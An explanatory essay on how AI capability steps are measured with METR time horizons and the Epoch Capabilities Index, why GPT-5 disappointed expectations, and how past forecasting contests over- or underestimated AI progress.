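# How people form expectations about the size of AI progress steps, and why expected jumps often exceed observed ones

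## What is a step in AI progress, and how is its size measured?

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind release a new artificial intelligence model every few months. Users, investors and researchers usually have some idea of how much better it will be than the last one, and they judge it against that expectation. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, note that large bets on infrastructure and much policy debate depend on how quickly AI capabilities advance. People often treat a single release as evidence of that pace. Whether it is good evidence depends on what they compared the model with, and in what units.

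### Steps and rates

A step is the difference in measured capability between a new model and a stated earlier model, the baseline. A rate of progress is the capability gained per unit of time, whatever the number of releases in between. One identity connects them:

expected step = rate of progress × time since the baseline model

The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale explained further down, has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI. OpenAI released its model o1 in December 2024 and o3 four months later, so the expected step was about 4.6 points. The observed step was 4.4. This match illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't test it, because each score is uncertain by a point or more and both models belong to the data behind the rate. If OpenAI had released an intermediate model halfway between them,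 users would have seen two steps of about 2.3 points at the same rate of progress.

Forecasters usually fit a trend line to past results and extend it to predict the score of a model released on a given date. That predicted score can serve as the baseline, and the new model is then judged by whether it scores above or below it.

### Benchmarks and saturation

To measure AI progress, researchers start with a benchmark, a fixed set of test tasks usually scored by the fraction a model solves. FrontierMath, for instance, contains a few hundred hard mathematics problems. Benchmark scores rank models tolerably well but are a poor guide to how far apart they are in ability. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* attributes this to the designers' choice of tasks, which stretches some parts of the scale and compresses others. If a model's FrontierMath score jumps by 20 percentage points,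 the cause might be a broad gain in mathematical ability or one new skill that lets the model solve 60 similar problems, and researchers can't tell which from the score alone.

Benchmarks also saturate, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that further gains hardly show. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's earlier models had already reached 93% on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 99% on HumanEval, a programming test, before GPT-5 appeared in August 2025. Benchmarks can also miss differences between weak models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the first GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, although GPT-2 was much more capable. Researchers respond by writing harder tests, but scores on these aren't comparable with scores on the old ones. As a result, according to the essay *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress;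 Everyone's Misreading It*, nobody has anything to draw a long-term trend line on. Two groups have tried to build a scale that covers a wider range of capabilities.

### Time horizon

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, uses human working time as its unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly from software engineering and machine learning. The shortest take a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script, and the longest take a professional more than a day of work. People with about five years of relevant experience attempted most of the tasks against the clock, and the geometric mean of their successful times became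 the task's length. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times. For every model the researchers fitted this curve:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h and β are estimated for each model. σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero. The success rate is therefore 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's time horizon. β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. If the gap is fivefold, the formula implies that a model still succeeds a little over a third of the time on tasks twice as long as its 50% horizon.

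Time horizons are easy to misread. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of tasks, not how long the model can run unattended. The human baseline is the time a task takes someone new to the project, such as a freelancer. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 has a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

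When Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against release date, the models fell close to a straight line, so the horizon doubles at regular intervals. They estimated this doubling time at 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240, over a period in which the horizon went from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for o3. They were more confident in the slope than in any one model's value, because a batch of tasks that happens to be easy raises all the models' horizons together. Given a doubling time, the identity above becomes a multiplication, in which the expected horizon is the old one times 2 raised to the power of (time elapsed ÷ doubling time).

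Even the measured rate of progress changes when the tasks change. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the suite to 228 tasks, and the doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Counting only models since 2024, it was 89 days. The effect on a single step can be larger. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the time horizon grew roughly 25-fold on the old suite (from 5.4 minutes to 138) and about 61-fold on the new one (from 3.5 minutes to 214).

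Saturation also limits this measure. METR labels measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already called the enlarged suite "nearly saturated".

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI ties its scale to no outside quantity. The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, is a single score per model, computed from many benchmarks, 41 of them according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. The method, which Ho and colleagues developed with Google DeepMind, rests on one equation:

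expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, meaning how sharply it separates models with capabilities near D. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. A fitting procedure then looks for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known results. It can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, as long as enough models overlap on enough benchmarks.

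Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty. When a model's ECI rises from 140 to 150, its expected score on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, rises from 25% to 72%. On WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems with a shallower slope, the expected score rises only from 39% to 59%. The same step would therefore look larger to someone who followed only ARC-AGI than to someone who followed only WeirdML.

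The equation determines only the relative distances between models, for instance that one gap is twice as wide as another. Adding the same number to every capability and difficulty doesn't change its predictions, and neither does multiplying them all by a constant and dividing the slopes by the same constant. Epoch AI therefore had to choose a zero and a unit, which it did by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

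### Why equal distances count as equal steps

Analysts treat equal ratios on the time-horizon scale as equal steps, so going from ten minutes to twenty counts as much as going from ten hours to twenty. On the ECI, they treat equal differences as equal steps. Epoch AI writes that a ten-point jump should in theory be as "impressive" from 100 to 110 as from 140 to 150.

The curves partly justify these scales. If a model's horizon doubles while β stays the same, its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) rise by the same factor on tasks of every length. Ten ECI points likewise multiply the odds on a given benchmark by a fixed factor wherever the model started. The other justification is convenience, since progress looks roughly straight on these scales. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* gives this as its reason for taking the logarithm of the horizon.

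The apparent size of a step depends on the units used to measure it. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) puts the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at about five hours and that of Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, at about twelve. That gain of about seven hours is larger than all the progress from the first language models to Opus 4.5, but it amounts to about one and a quarter doublings.

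Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's data with a more flexible curve, which lets the difficulty of a task for AI rise unevenly with the time it takes humans. This curve predicted results on held-out tasks better than the standard fit. It showed that difficulty is nearly flat across tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes. A jump in time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. The correction matters most for models of the GPT-4 era, while the two curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data. Any step measured from GPT-4 therefore includes a range where small gains in ability lengthened the horizon a lot.

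The two measures broadly agree. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores closely tracked the logarithm of the time horizon (R² of 0.85), and when the ECI launched, about five points corresponded to one doubling of the time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year means a doubling about every 130 days. METR's own doubling time is almost the same for models since 2023, but a good deal shorter for models since 2024. The agreement is somewhat reassuring, but both measures assume the same S-shaped curve, so it can't show that the curve is right.

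### What counts as an expectation

People use "expectation" for both numerical forecasts and informal hopes, so a release can meet one expectation and fall short of another. A numerical forecast assigns probabilities to the possible results on a specific measure at a specific date. An informal hope, such as for a model that will feel like a leap, has no set measure or date. Nobody can score such a hope afterwards, but it probably accounts for a good part of the disappointment with GPT-5.

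People also hold thresholds, which are values that would change their minds about a larger theory. When GPT-5 came out, tdo (2025) posted METR's results in *tdko's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong. GPT-5 had a record horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success, and 25 minutes at 80%. One reader replied that the 25 minutes looked like strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential growth model in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. The growth model required a horizon of four hours by the end of 2025, whether or not the reader ever expected one.

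Cotra's essay gives her January 2026 forecast of the longest 50% time horizon at the end of that year. Starting from five hours and assuming a little less than two doublings a year, she got somewhat under 20 hours. She raised this to a median of 24 hours because recent doublings might have been faster. She put a 60% chance on the horizon falling between about 15 hours (her 20th percentile) and about 40 hours (her 80th).

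Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated forecaster gives a hundred ranges like that one, about sixty of the outcomes should fall inside. One outcome is weak evidence of calibration, since Cotra had given a real chance even to a result of 45 hours. Still, by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative, because Opus 4.6 had already reached twelve hours with ten months to go. It may never be possible to confirm this clearly with METR's task suite, because the confidence interval on those twelve hours ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and her median of 24 hours is beyond the range where METR considers the suite reliable.

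### Fast progress and disappointing releases

Cotra expected too little progress, whereas many people waiting for GPT-5 overestimated how large a step it would be. Epoch AI calculates that GPT-5's 25-fold gain in time horizon over GPT-4 was nevertheless consistent with the long-term trend, as was GPT-4's 36-fold gain over GPT-3.

Measured progress has not slowed since. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and concluded that by October 2026 the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times and warned that easily checked tasks may exaggerate the gain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most useful from the published report, so readers must take much of the finding on trust. *AI R&D-relevant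 model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) adds that those capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

The disappointed users may be right, and the benchmarks may overstate what models can do. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data on AI use inside OpenAI and Google that the tasks models can handle in real research are far shorter than the benchmark trends project. That may well explain some of the disappointment, but it doesn't explain why Cotra's forecast of the benchmark itself was too low.

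## What did people expect of GPT-5, and what arrived?

GPT-5, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025, is the best-documented case of an AI model that disappointed people. More than a year earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said how large an improvement he expected. Reporters had covered OpenAI's first attempt to build the model, which fell short, and METR measured the released model.

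### Hopes for GPT-4 and promises about GPT-5

In January 2023, two months after ChatGPT appeared, the journalist Connie Loizos asked Altman about GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO dampens expectations for GPT-4 and AI text detectors* describes how people on social media were guessing at its power from its rumoured number of parameters, the adjustable values in a neural network. Altman called the rumours ridiculous and said, "People are begging to be disappointed and they will be," as quoted in Kahn (2023), *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe’*. His reason, given in the longer extracts in Smoking Robot's *14 Highlights From Sam Altman's Interview*, was that people seemed to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match humans at most intellectual work, and OpenAI didn't have one.

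GPT-4 came out that March and mostly surprised people instead. Competitors needed a year to catch up, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. Companies such as Duolingo and Morgan Stanley built it into their products, and well-known researchers began to warn publicly about the risks of advanced AI, according to Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*. Altman's warning fit the next model much better.

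By then Altman had stopped lowering expectations. At the World Economic Forum in Davos, he asked what it would mean if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-4 is just a preview*. In March 2024 he made this a forecast, telling the podcaster Lex Fridman that he expected the "delta" between GPT-4 and GPT-5 to be the same as that between GPT-3 and GPT-4 (Morris, 2024, *Sam Altman is over GPT-4*). Futurism reports that he promised a "similar" leap again in February 2025, but doesn't say where, so the 2024 interview is stronger evidence. That same February, he told an audience in Berlin, "I don't think I'm going to be smarter than GPT-5", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman doubts he'll be smarter than GPT-5*.

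Altman made a definite comparison but named no measure, so anyone who wants to check his forecast must first choose one. His forecast is therefore more specific than an informal hope but less specific than a numerical forecast.

Some people expected less. In autumn 2023, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, raised the possibility of failure in *What if GPT-5 didn't meet expectations?*. He wrote that perhaps no unreleased product except the iPhone had ever carried such expectations. Altman had told the US Senate in May 2023 that OpenAI wasn't training GPT-5 and had no plans to do so for six months. Marcus guessed that the company had already run tests and disliked the results. Later reporting supports his guess that OpenAI was having difficulty, but doesn't clearly support his timing.

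### The model that became GPT-4.5

People had a technical reason to expect another leap. In 2020, OpenAI researchers had published "scaling laws", which describe how language models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained on more data with more computing power. GPT-3 and GPT-4 were each much larger than the model before, and many people assumed that GPT-5 would be larger again and correspondingly better.

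OpenAI tried to build that model under the code name Orion. The *Wall Street Journal* described the effort in December 2024, in passages reproduced in the online timeline *GPT 5*. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had expected the model around mid-2024. OpenAI began a trial of a new design in mid-2023, but it ran so slowly that a full-sized version looked extremely expensive. In May 2024 OpenAI started another large training run, and the researchers discovered only after it began that their data was less varied than they had thought. They had spent too much to start again, so they looked for more data while the run continued. Six months of training could cost about half a billion dollars in computing alone. People close to the project said Orion outperformed OpenAI's existing models, but not by enough to justify the cost of running it.

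The news site The Information reported in November 2024 that Orion improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Newport, in *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, compares this with what Altman had been telling employees that spring, that Orion would be significantly better than GPT-4. OpenAI's leaders therefore knew about the shortfall months before the public saw the model.

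On 12 February 2025 Altman published a new plan, which Willison (2025) reproduces. OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5 and give the name GPT-5 to a system that combined several of its technologies, including o3, a reasoning model that writes out intermediate steps before it answers. A close reading of the plan showed that GPT-5 would no longer be the giant successor to GPT-4. Few people seem to have lowered their expectations, and Altman's Berlin remark that same month probably helped keep them high.

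GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February. According to BGR's *Sam Altman says GPT-4.5 feels like AGI* (2025), Altman had described it a few days earlier as a "feel the AGI" moment for testers. At the launch, however, he warned that it "won't crush benchmarks". Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, reports that it clearly beat GPT-4o, OpenAI's standard model at the time, on general knowledge. Many early users found it worse than existing reasoning models at mathematics, coding and logic. It also cost 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. OpenAI at first described GPT-4.5 in its technical paper as "not a frontier model", but deleted the line within hours. Marcus called the release "a nothing burger".

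Two former employees told Kahn that OpenAI had originally intended Orion, the model it released as GPT-4.5, to be GPT-5. Their account agrees with the *Journal*'s. If they are right, GPT-4.5 is the clearest failure among these models, because OpenAI itself judged that it didn't deserve the name GPT-5.

### The launch of GPT-5

Understanding AI argues that disappointment with GPT-5 was inevitable because GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had each been so consequential, which is plausible. It also argues that OpenAI did nothing in particular to hype the new model, which the record seems to contradict. Before the launch, Altman posted about the Death Star, the planet-destroying space station in *Star Wars*, and one user quoted in *GPT-5 failed the hype test* said that "everyone shifted expectations" afterwards. OpenAI advertised a "significant leap in intelligence". Smith (2025), in *ChatGPT-5 underwhelming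 you?*, reports that at the unveiling Altman compared GPT-3 to a high-school student, GPT-4 to a college student and GPT-5 to an expert.

GPT-5 arrived as a system with a "router" that sent ordinary questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model, according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025). The router failed on the first day. Axios' *OpenAI's big GPT-5 launch gets bumpy* (2025) quotes Altman as saying that GPT-5 "seemed way dumber" as a result. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models without warning. Many users missed GPT-4o's warmer manner, and the company brought that model back. Altman soon conceded that OpenAI had botched the launch, Roytburg (2025) reports in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘totally screwed up’ its GPT-5 launch*.

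These faults explain some of the bad first impressions, but some of GPT-5's scores were also unimpressive. *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* reports that GPT-5 scored 9.9% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, while Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 16%. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher at Princeton, told *Wired* that GPT-5 mostly did worse than other models in his team's tests but was very cheap. One benchmark cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Anthropic's Opus 4.1.

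OpenAI had chosen that trade-off. Altman said afterwards that the company could have made "another giant model" but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it had also optimised GPT-5 to be cheap to run. The blogger thezvi quotes the remark in *GPT-5* and adds that people judged the model as though OpenAI had used far more computing power on it than it had. If so, the launch was a poor test of what a much larger model could do, and Orion was a better one.

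### The argument about a stall

Within two weeks, commentators were discussing the whole field and not just GPT-5. The *Financial Times* asked whether AI was "hitting a wall", and *New Scientist* reported that GPT-5's modest gains suggested a slowdown. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, told the *Financial Times* that people had expected "something totally new" and hadn't got it. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong", arguing that the leading models were clustering at similar scores and none was advancing rapidly ahead of the others to superintelligence.

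Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, made the most careful case for a stall in the *New Yorker*. He argued that scaling worked up to GPT-4 and then faltered, citing Orion and Grok 3. xAI trained Grok 3 with many times the computing power reportedly used for GPT-4, but it did not beat its rivals by much. In Newport's account, the companies then turned to post-training (further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text) and to letting models compute for longer before answering. He accepted that these methods had improved programming, but considered the gains narrow, more like a software update than the broad advances of earlier years. He also doubted the reasoning benchmarks, because researchers at Apple had found that reasoning models' performance collapsed on puzzles beyond a modest complexity. He concluded that AI might make "steady but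 gradual advances" over the next few years.

Many practitioners rated the model more highly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called it "phenomenal". The programmer Simon Willison wrote that it was not dramatically different from earlier models but that it "rarely screws up". The developer Kieran Klassen thought it was very good but more like something from a year earlier.

Other replies dealt with the pace of the field. Dean Ball, whom thezvi quotes, judged that the leading models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1 and o3 in that period, and in September 2024 Altman had said that the company once considered calling o1 GPT-5. Obsolete complained that commentators compared GPT-5 with rival models a few months old but had compared GPT-4 with much older technology. On a composite of leading benchmarks, GPT-4 scored 25 out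 of 100 and GPT-5 scored 69. *New Scientist* had relied partly on MMLU, which was already nearly saturated.

Obsolete also accused the *Financial Times* of making the evidence fit a story. The newspaper quoted Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, as saying that people would naturally focus more on applications than on AGI. It left out his next sentence, that the technology was still advancing very rapidly, until he complained. Both defenders worried that officials in Washington would conclude that they could ignore AGI. Obsolete points out that President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 chips to China soon after Sacks's post. thezvi notes that the administration had already wanted to sell more American chips for months, and seems right to doubt that GPT-5 changed much there.

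### Epoch AI's comparison

Epoch AI compared the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 with the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Its researchers collected scores from their own database, release announcements and public leaderboards, and calculated how much each major version had improved on the previous one. Few benchmarks can measure all three models, so they used different benchmarks for the two periods. They looked for tests that the AI community cited widely at the time, especially ones on which the earlier model had struggled, to capture the progress people perceived. They found large gains in both periods.

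Epoch AI calls this method "naive" and acknowledges its limits. The researchers measured gains in raw percentage points, which treats a rise from 50% to 55% like one from 90% to 95%, though the second may be harder and matter more. They also lacked some scores for the original GPT-4, so they used a June 2023 update for two benchmarks and GPT-4 Turbo from April 2024 for a set of competition mathematics problems. Both substitutes probably make the step to GPT-5 look smaller than it was.

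The choice of benchmarks is a bigger problem. If researchers pick tests that the old model did badly on and that people were still discussing when the new one was released, they are likely to find a large gain for any pair of models. The comparison is therefore evidence against the claim that nothing had improved since GPT-4, but it can't show which of the two steps was larger.

METR's time horizon is better suited to that question because it puts all three models on one scale. Epoch AI reports a 36-fold gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and a 25-fold gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The table compares these gains with the time between releases, which Obsolete counts as 34 months and 29 months. The other rows are calculated from these figures, and the last also uses Kwa and colleagues' doubling time of 207 days.

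| | GPT-3 to GPT-4 | GPT-4 to GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in 50% time horizon | 36-fold | 25-fold |
| Number of doublings | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| Months between releases | 34 | 29 |
| Months per doubling | 6.6 | 6.2 |
| Gain expected from the trend | about 30-fold | about 19-fold |

The step to GPT-5 was about half a doubling smaller than the step to GPT-4, but progress was slightly faster. The shorter wait is enough to explain the smaller step, because GPT-5 followed its predecessor five months sooner than GPT-4 had, and half a doubling takes about three and a half months at the trend rate.

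These figures are all imprecise. Using an enlarged task suite, METR later estimated the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 at about 61-fold, so the difference between 25-fold and 36-fold shouldn't carry much weight. The trend is also easy to match, because the 95% confidence interval for its doubling time allows any gain from 13-fold to 39-fold. Comparing GPT-5 with the trend is still a real test, since Kwa and colleagues fitted the trend before GPT-5 existed.

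### Smaller than promised, and on trend

On METR's original suite, Altman's forecast of an equal "delta" was nearly right. A 36-fold gain over GPT-4 would have given GPT-5 a time horizon of about three and a quarter hours, and its measured horizon was two and a quarter. Futurism wrote that his promise "couldn't be further from the truth", which is too strong on this evidence. His comparison of GPT-5 with an expert was less accurate. The Week's *GPT-5* reports that users soon posted examples of the model miscounting the letter b in "blueberry", which is not expert behaviour however long its time horizon.

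Critics can fairly say that GPT-5 was a modest advance on the models people were already using. Even thezvi grants that the direct jump from GPT-4o and o3 was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, and that OpenAI oversold it. Critics can also say that OpenAI failed to repeat the earlier leap by building a much bigger model. Orion is good evidence of that failure, but weaker evidence that scaling had stopped working in general, because its training data had a known fault. Neither point shows that AI progress stalled, since OpenAI switched methods and, by METR's measure, kept up its pace.

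GPT-5's defenders can say that it roughly matched the trend for a model released in August 2025, at least on METR's mostly software-related tasks. Reasoning models gained most on such work, so the result doesn't rebut Newport's charge that progress had become narrow. It also doesn't show that users gained as much as the scores suggest. Obsolete itself mentions a METR experiment in which AI tools may have slowed programmers down while making them feel faster.

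Newport's forecast covered several years, so it's too early to judge it fully, but the measured rate of progress has not slowed as he suggested. In January 2026 Willison described GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5, both released in late 2025, as an "inflection point". He wrote that the models had improved only incrementally but could suddenly solve many harder coding problems. This is only weak evidence against Newport's forecast, because he had named programming as one of the few fields that AI would change dramatically.

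## Do forecasts of AI progress run too high or too low?

Most of the people GPT-5 disappointed had never put a number on what they expected. Since 2019, however, several organisations have asked forecasters for numbers and later compared them with what happened. The results don't show that forecasters generally expect too much. They have mostly underestimated benchmark scores, by a wide margin in 2021 and 2022 and by less in 2025. They have overestimated some other things, including how much the public would worry about AI, and progress has so far been slower than the very rapid pace described in *AI 2027*.

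Forecasters in these contests usually give a probability distribution. They think the result is as likely to land above the distribution's median as below it, so a single result above the median is only weak evidence that forecasts run too low. Forecasts run too low if results repeatedly land above the medians, or so far above them that forecasters had considered such results nearly impossible.

### A contest on four benchmarks

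In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, opened a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each of four benchmarks. Forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each benchmark by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MMLU and MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems that Steinhardt's group had built. The other two tested recognising actions in short videos and classifying images altered to fool AI systems.

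The best MATH score was 6.9% when the forecasters made their predictions. They expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. Both results were far into the upper tails of the forecasters' distributions. Video recognition also improved somewhat faster than they expected, while progress on the altered images was somewhat slower.

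The MATH forecast missed by so much partly because of timing. Google published Minerva's 50.3% result on the day the forecasting question resolved. The previous best was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. But the miss was not just bad luck. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, to predict the MATH score for 2026, and Minerva reached about the 75th percentile of that forecast four years early. Samotsvety was also free to give very wide distributions, which Hypermind's software prevented its users from entering.

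In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023, and they were good. The MATH result, 69.6%, fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution, and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting site, did about as well. Steinhardt had listed possible sources of improvement and expected only some to materialise, but most did. He had also forgotten that developers would train larger models on more data.

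This is limited evidence that forecasters improve after feedback. Hypermind's forecasters could learn from the same first year, and although the next MATH result fell within their range, the MMLU result was again far above it. It's also hard to say how much Steinhardt himself improved, because in 2021 he had recorded only an impression that the contest's forecast of just over 50% on MATH by 2025 was surprisingly high.

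### Computing power, papers and markets

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a wider set of questions from Metaculus. Besides benchmarks, these covered computing power, the number of research papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had a clear answer. Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, checked at which percentile of Metaculus's prediction each answer fell. If predictions are unbiased, the answers should spread evenly over the percentiles. Taken together, the 69 answers were consistent with an even spread.

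Overall, errors in opposite directions balanced out. Benchmark scores rose faster than the crowd predicted, while computing power and paper counts rose more slowly. Economic indicators were slightly lower than predicted, but chance could explain the gap. The crowd's overestimates were often large, with the outcome falling below the 10th percentile of its forecast more often than between the 10th and the 50th.

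The overestimates are weaker evidence about AI than they look. Prieto notes that one of the computing measures counted the world's top supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The number of new papers in a six-month window may depend as much on conference deadlines as on growth in the field. The predictions were also not very accurate overall. About 70% beat a uniform guess over the allowed range, but their average score was well below that of predictions on Metaculus's other questions of the same type.

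Two other checks from those years found no underestimation overall. Prieto compared the tournament with an earlier Metaculus series, from late 2019 and early 2020, in which AI safety experts took part. Forecasts on its 34 resolved questions showed no bias in either direction. He also cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. Most of this evidence predates ChatGPT.

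### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The largest miss on record comes from a tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast threats to humanity, including AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Some were experts in these fields, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* scores the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

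Four of these concerned what AI systems could do. Besides MATH and MMLU, participants forecast scores on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts, and the year an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the best school students. AI systems reached that level in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*.

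| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY score | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The participants underestimated AI progress but overestimated progress in two other technologies, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. Their median forecasts for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity were $3.50 per kilogram among experts and $4.50 among superforecasters, but the actual cost was $7.50. They also expected machines to capture at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did.

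Some superforecasters learned during the tournament. In their first forecasts, around July 2022, the superforecasters put the 95th percentile for the 2024 MATH score at 55%, barely above what Minerva had just reached. They later raised their forecasts, and one participant cited the first year of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress. Even then, they gave the eventual result less than a one in ten chance.

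Across all 38 questions, the Forecasting Research Institute found that individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other assuming that the current trend continues. The median forecast was much more accurate than individual forecasts but still didn't beat the trend rule. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about rare events and slow-moving quantities, so the result doesn't prove that the trend rule would have done as well on the AI questions alone.

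### Forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a website about AI progress, collected forecasts for the end of 2025 from 421 people, mostly recruited through its newsletter and posts on X. Epoch AI, which analysed the results, describes the typical respondent as a junior AI professional. Half of the respondents expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, and three-quarters gave a chance of more than 10% that such machines would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. This group therefore seems more likely than most to expect too much of AI.

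| Quantity | At the time of the survey | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 = human experts' level) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
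| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open, and the starting values for RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath include it.

The median respondent overestimated the year's gain on only one of the five benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified. The expected gain was about 16 points, and the actual gain was 9. Some had argued that companies tune their models for this benchmark and that scores usually rise quickly towards the maximum once they start to climb. Epoch AI finds these arguments reasonable and can't fully explain why scores didn't rise further.

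On Cybench, by contrast, the median respondent expected a gain of 27 points, and the actual gain was 47. Many respondents thought companies would hesitate to report high scores on a hacking test for fear of scrutiny. Their forecasts were therefore too low partly because they misjudged what companies would publish, not just what the models could do.

OSWorld scores from before and after July 2025 aren't strictly comparable, because the benchmark's maintainers changed most of its tasks that month. The RE-Bench result comes from only five of the seven problems, and untested models might have done better.

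Respondents could also give a range they thought had an 80% chance of containing the outcome. On the benchmarks, these ranges contained the outcome 70% to 87% of the time, so they were well calibrated. By contrast, the MATH and MMLU results in Steinhardt's first contest fell far outside what forecasters considered likely. However, well under half of the survey's respondents gave usable ranges, and they may have been the more careful ones.

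On revenue, the ranges contained the outcome only 58% of the time. The starting figure of $4.7 billion was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. But many respondents also assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold in a year, and it grew almost fivefold. Even threefold growth from the correct figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

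Forecasts about public opinion, by contrast, ran too high. Some forecasters expected job losses and safety worries to make technology a leading political concern, but the share of Americans who named it as one barely changed.

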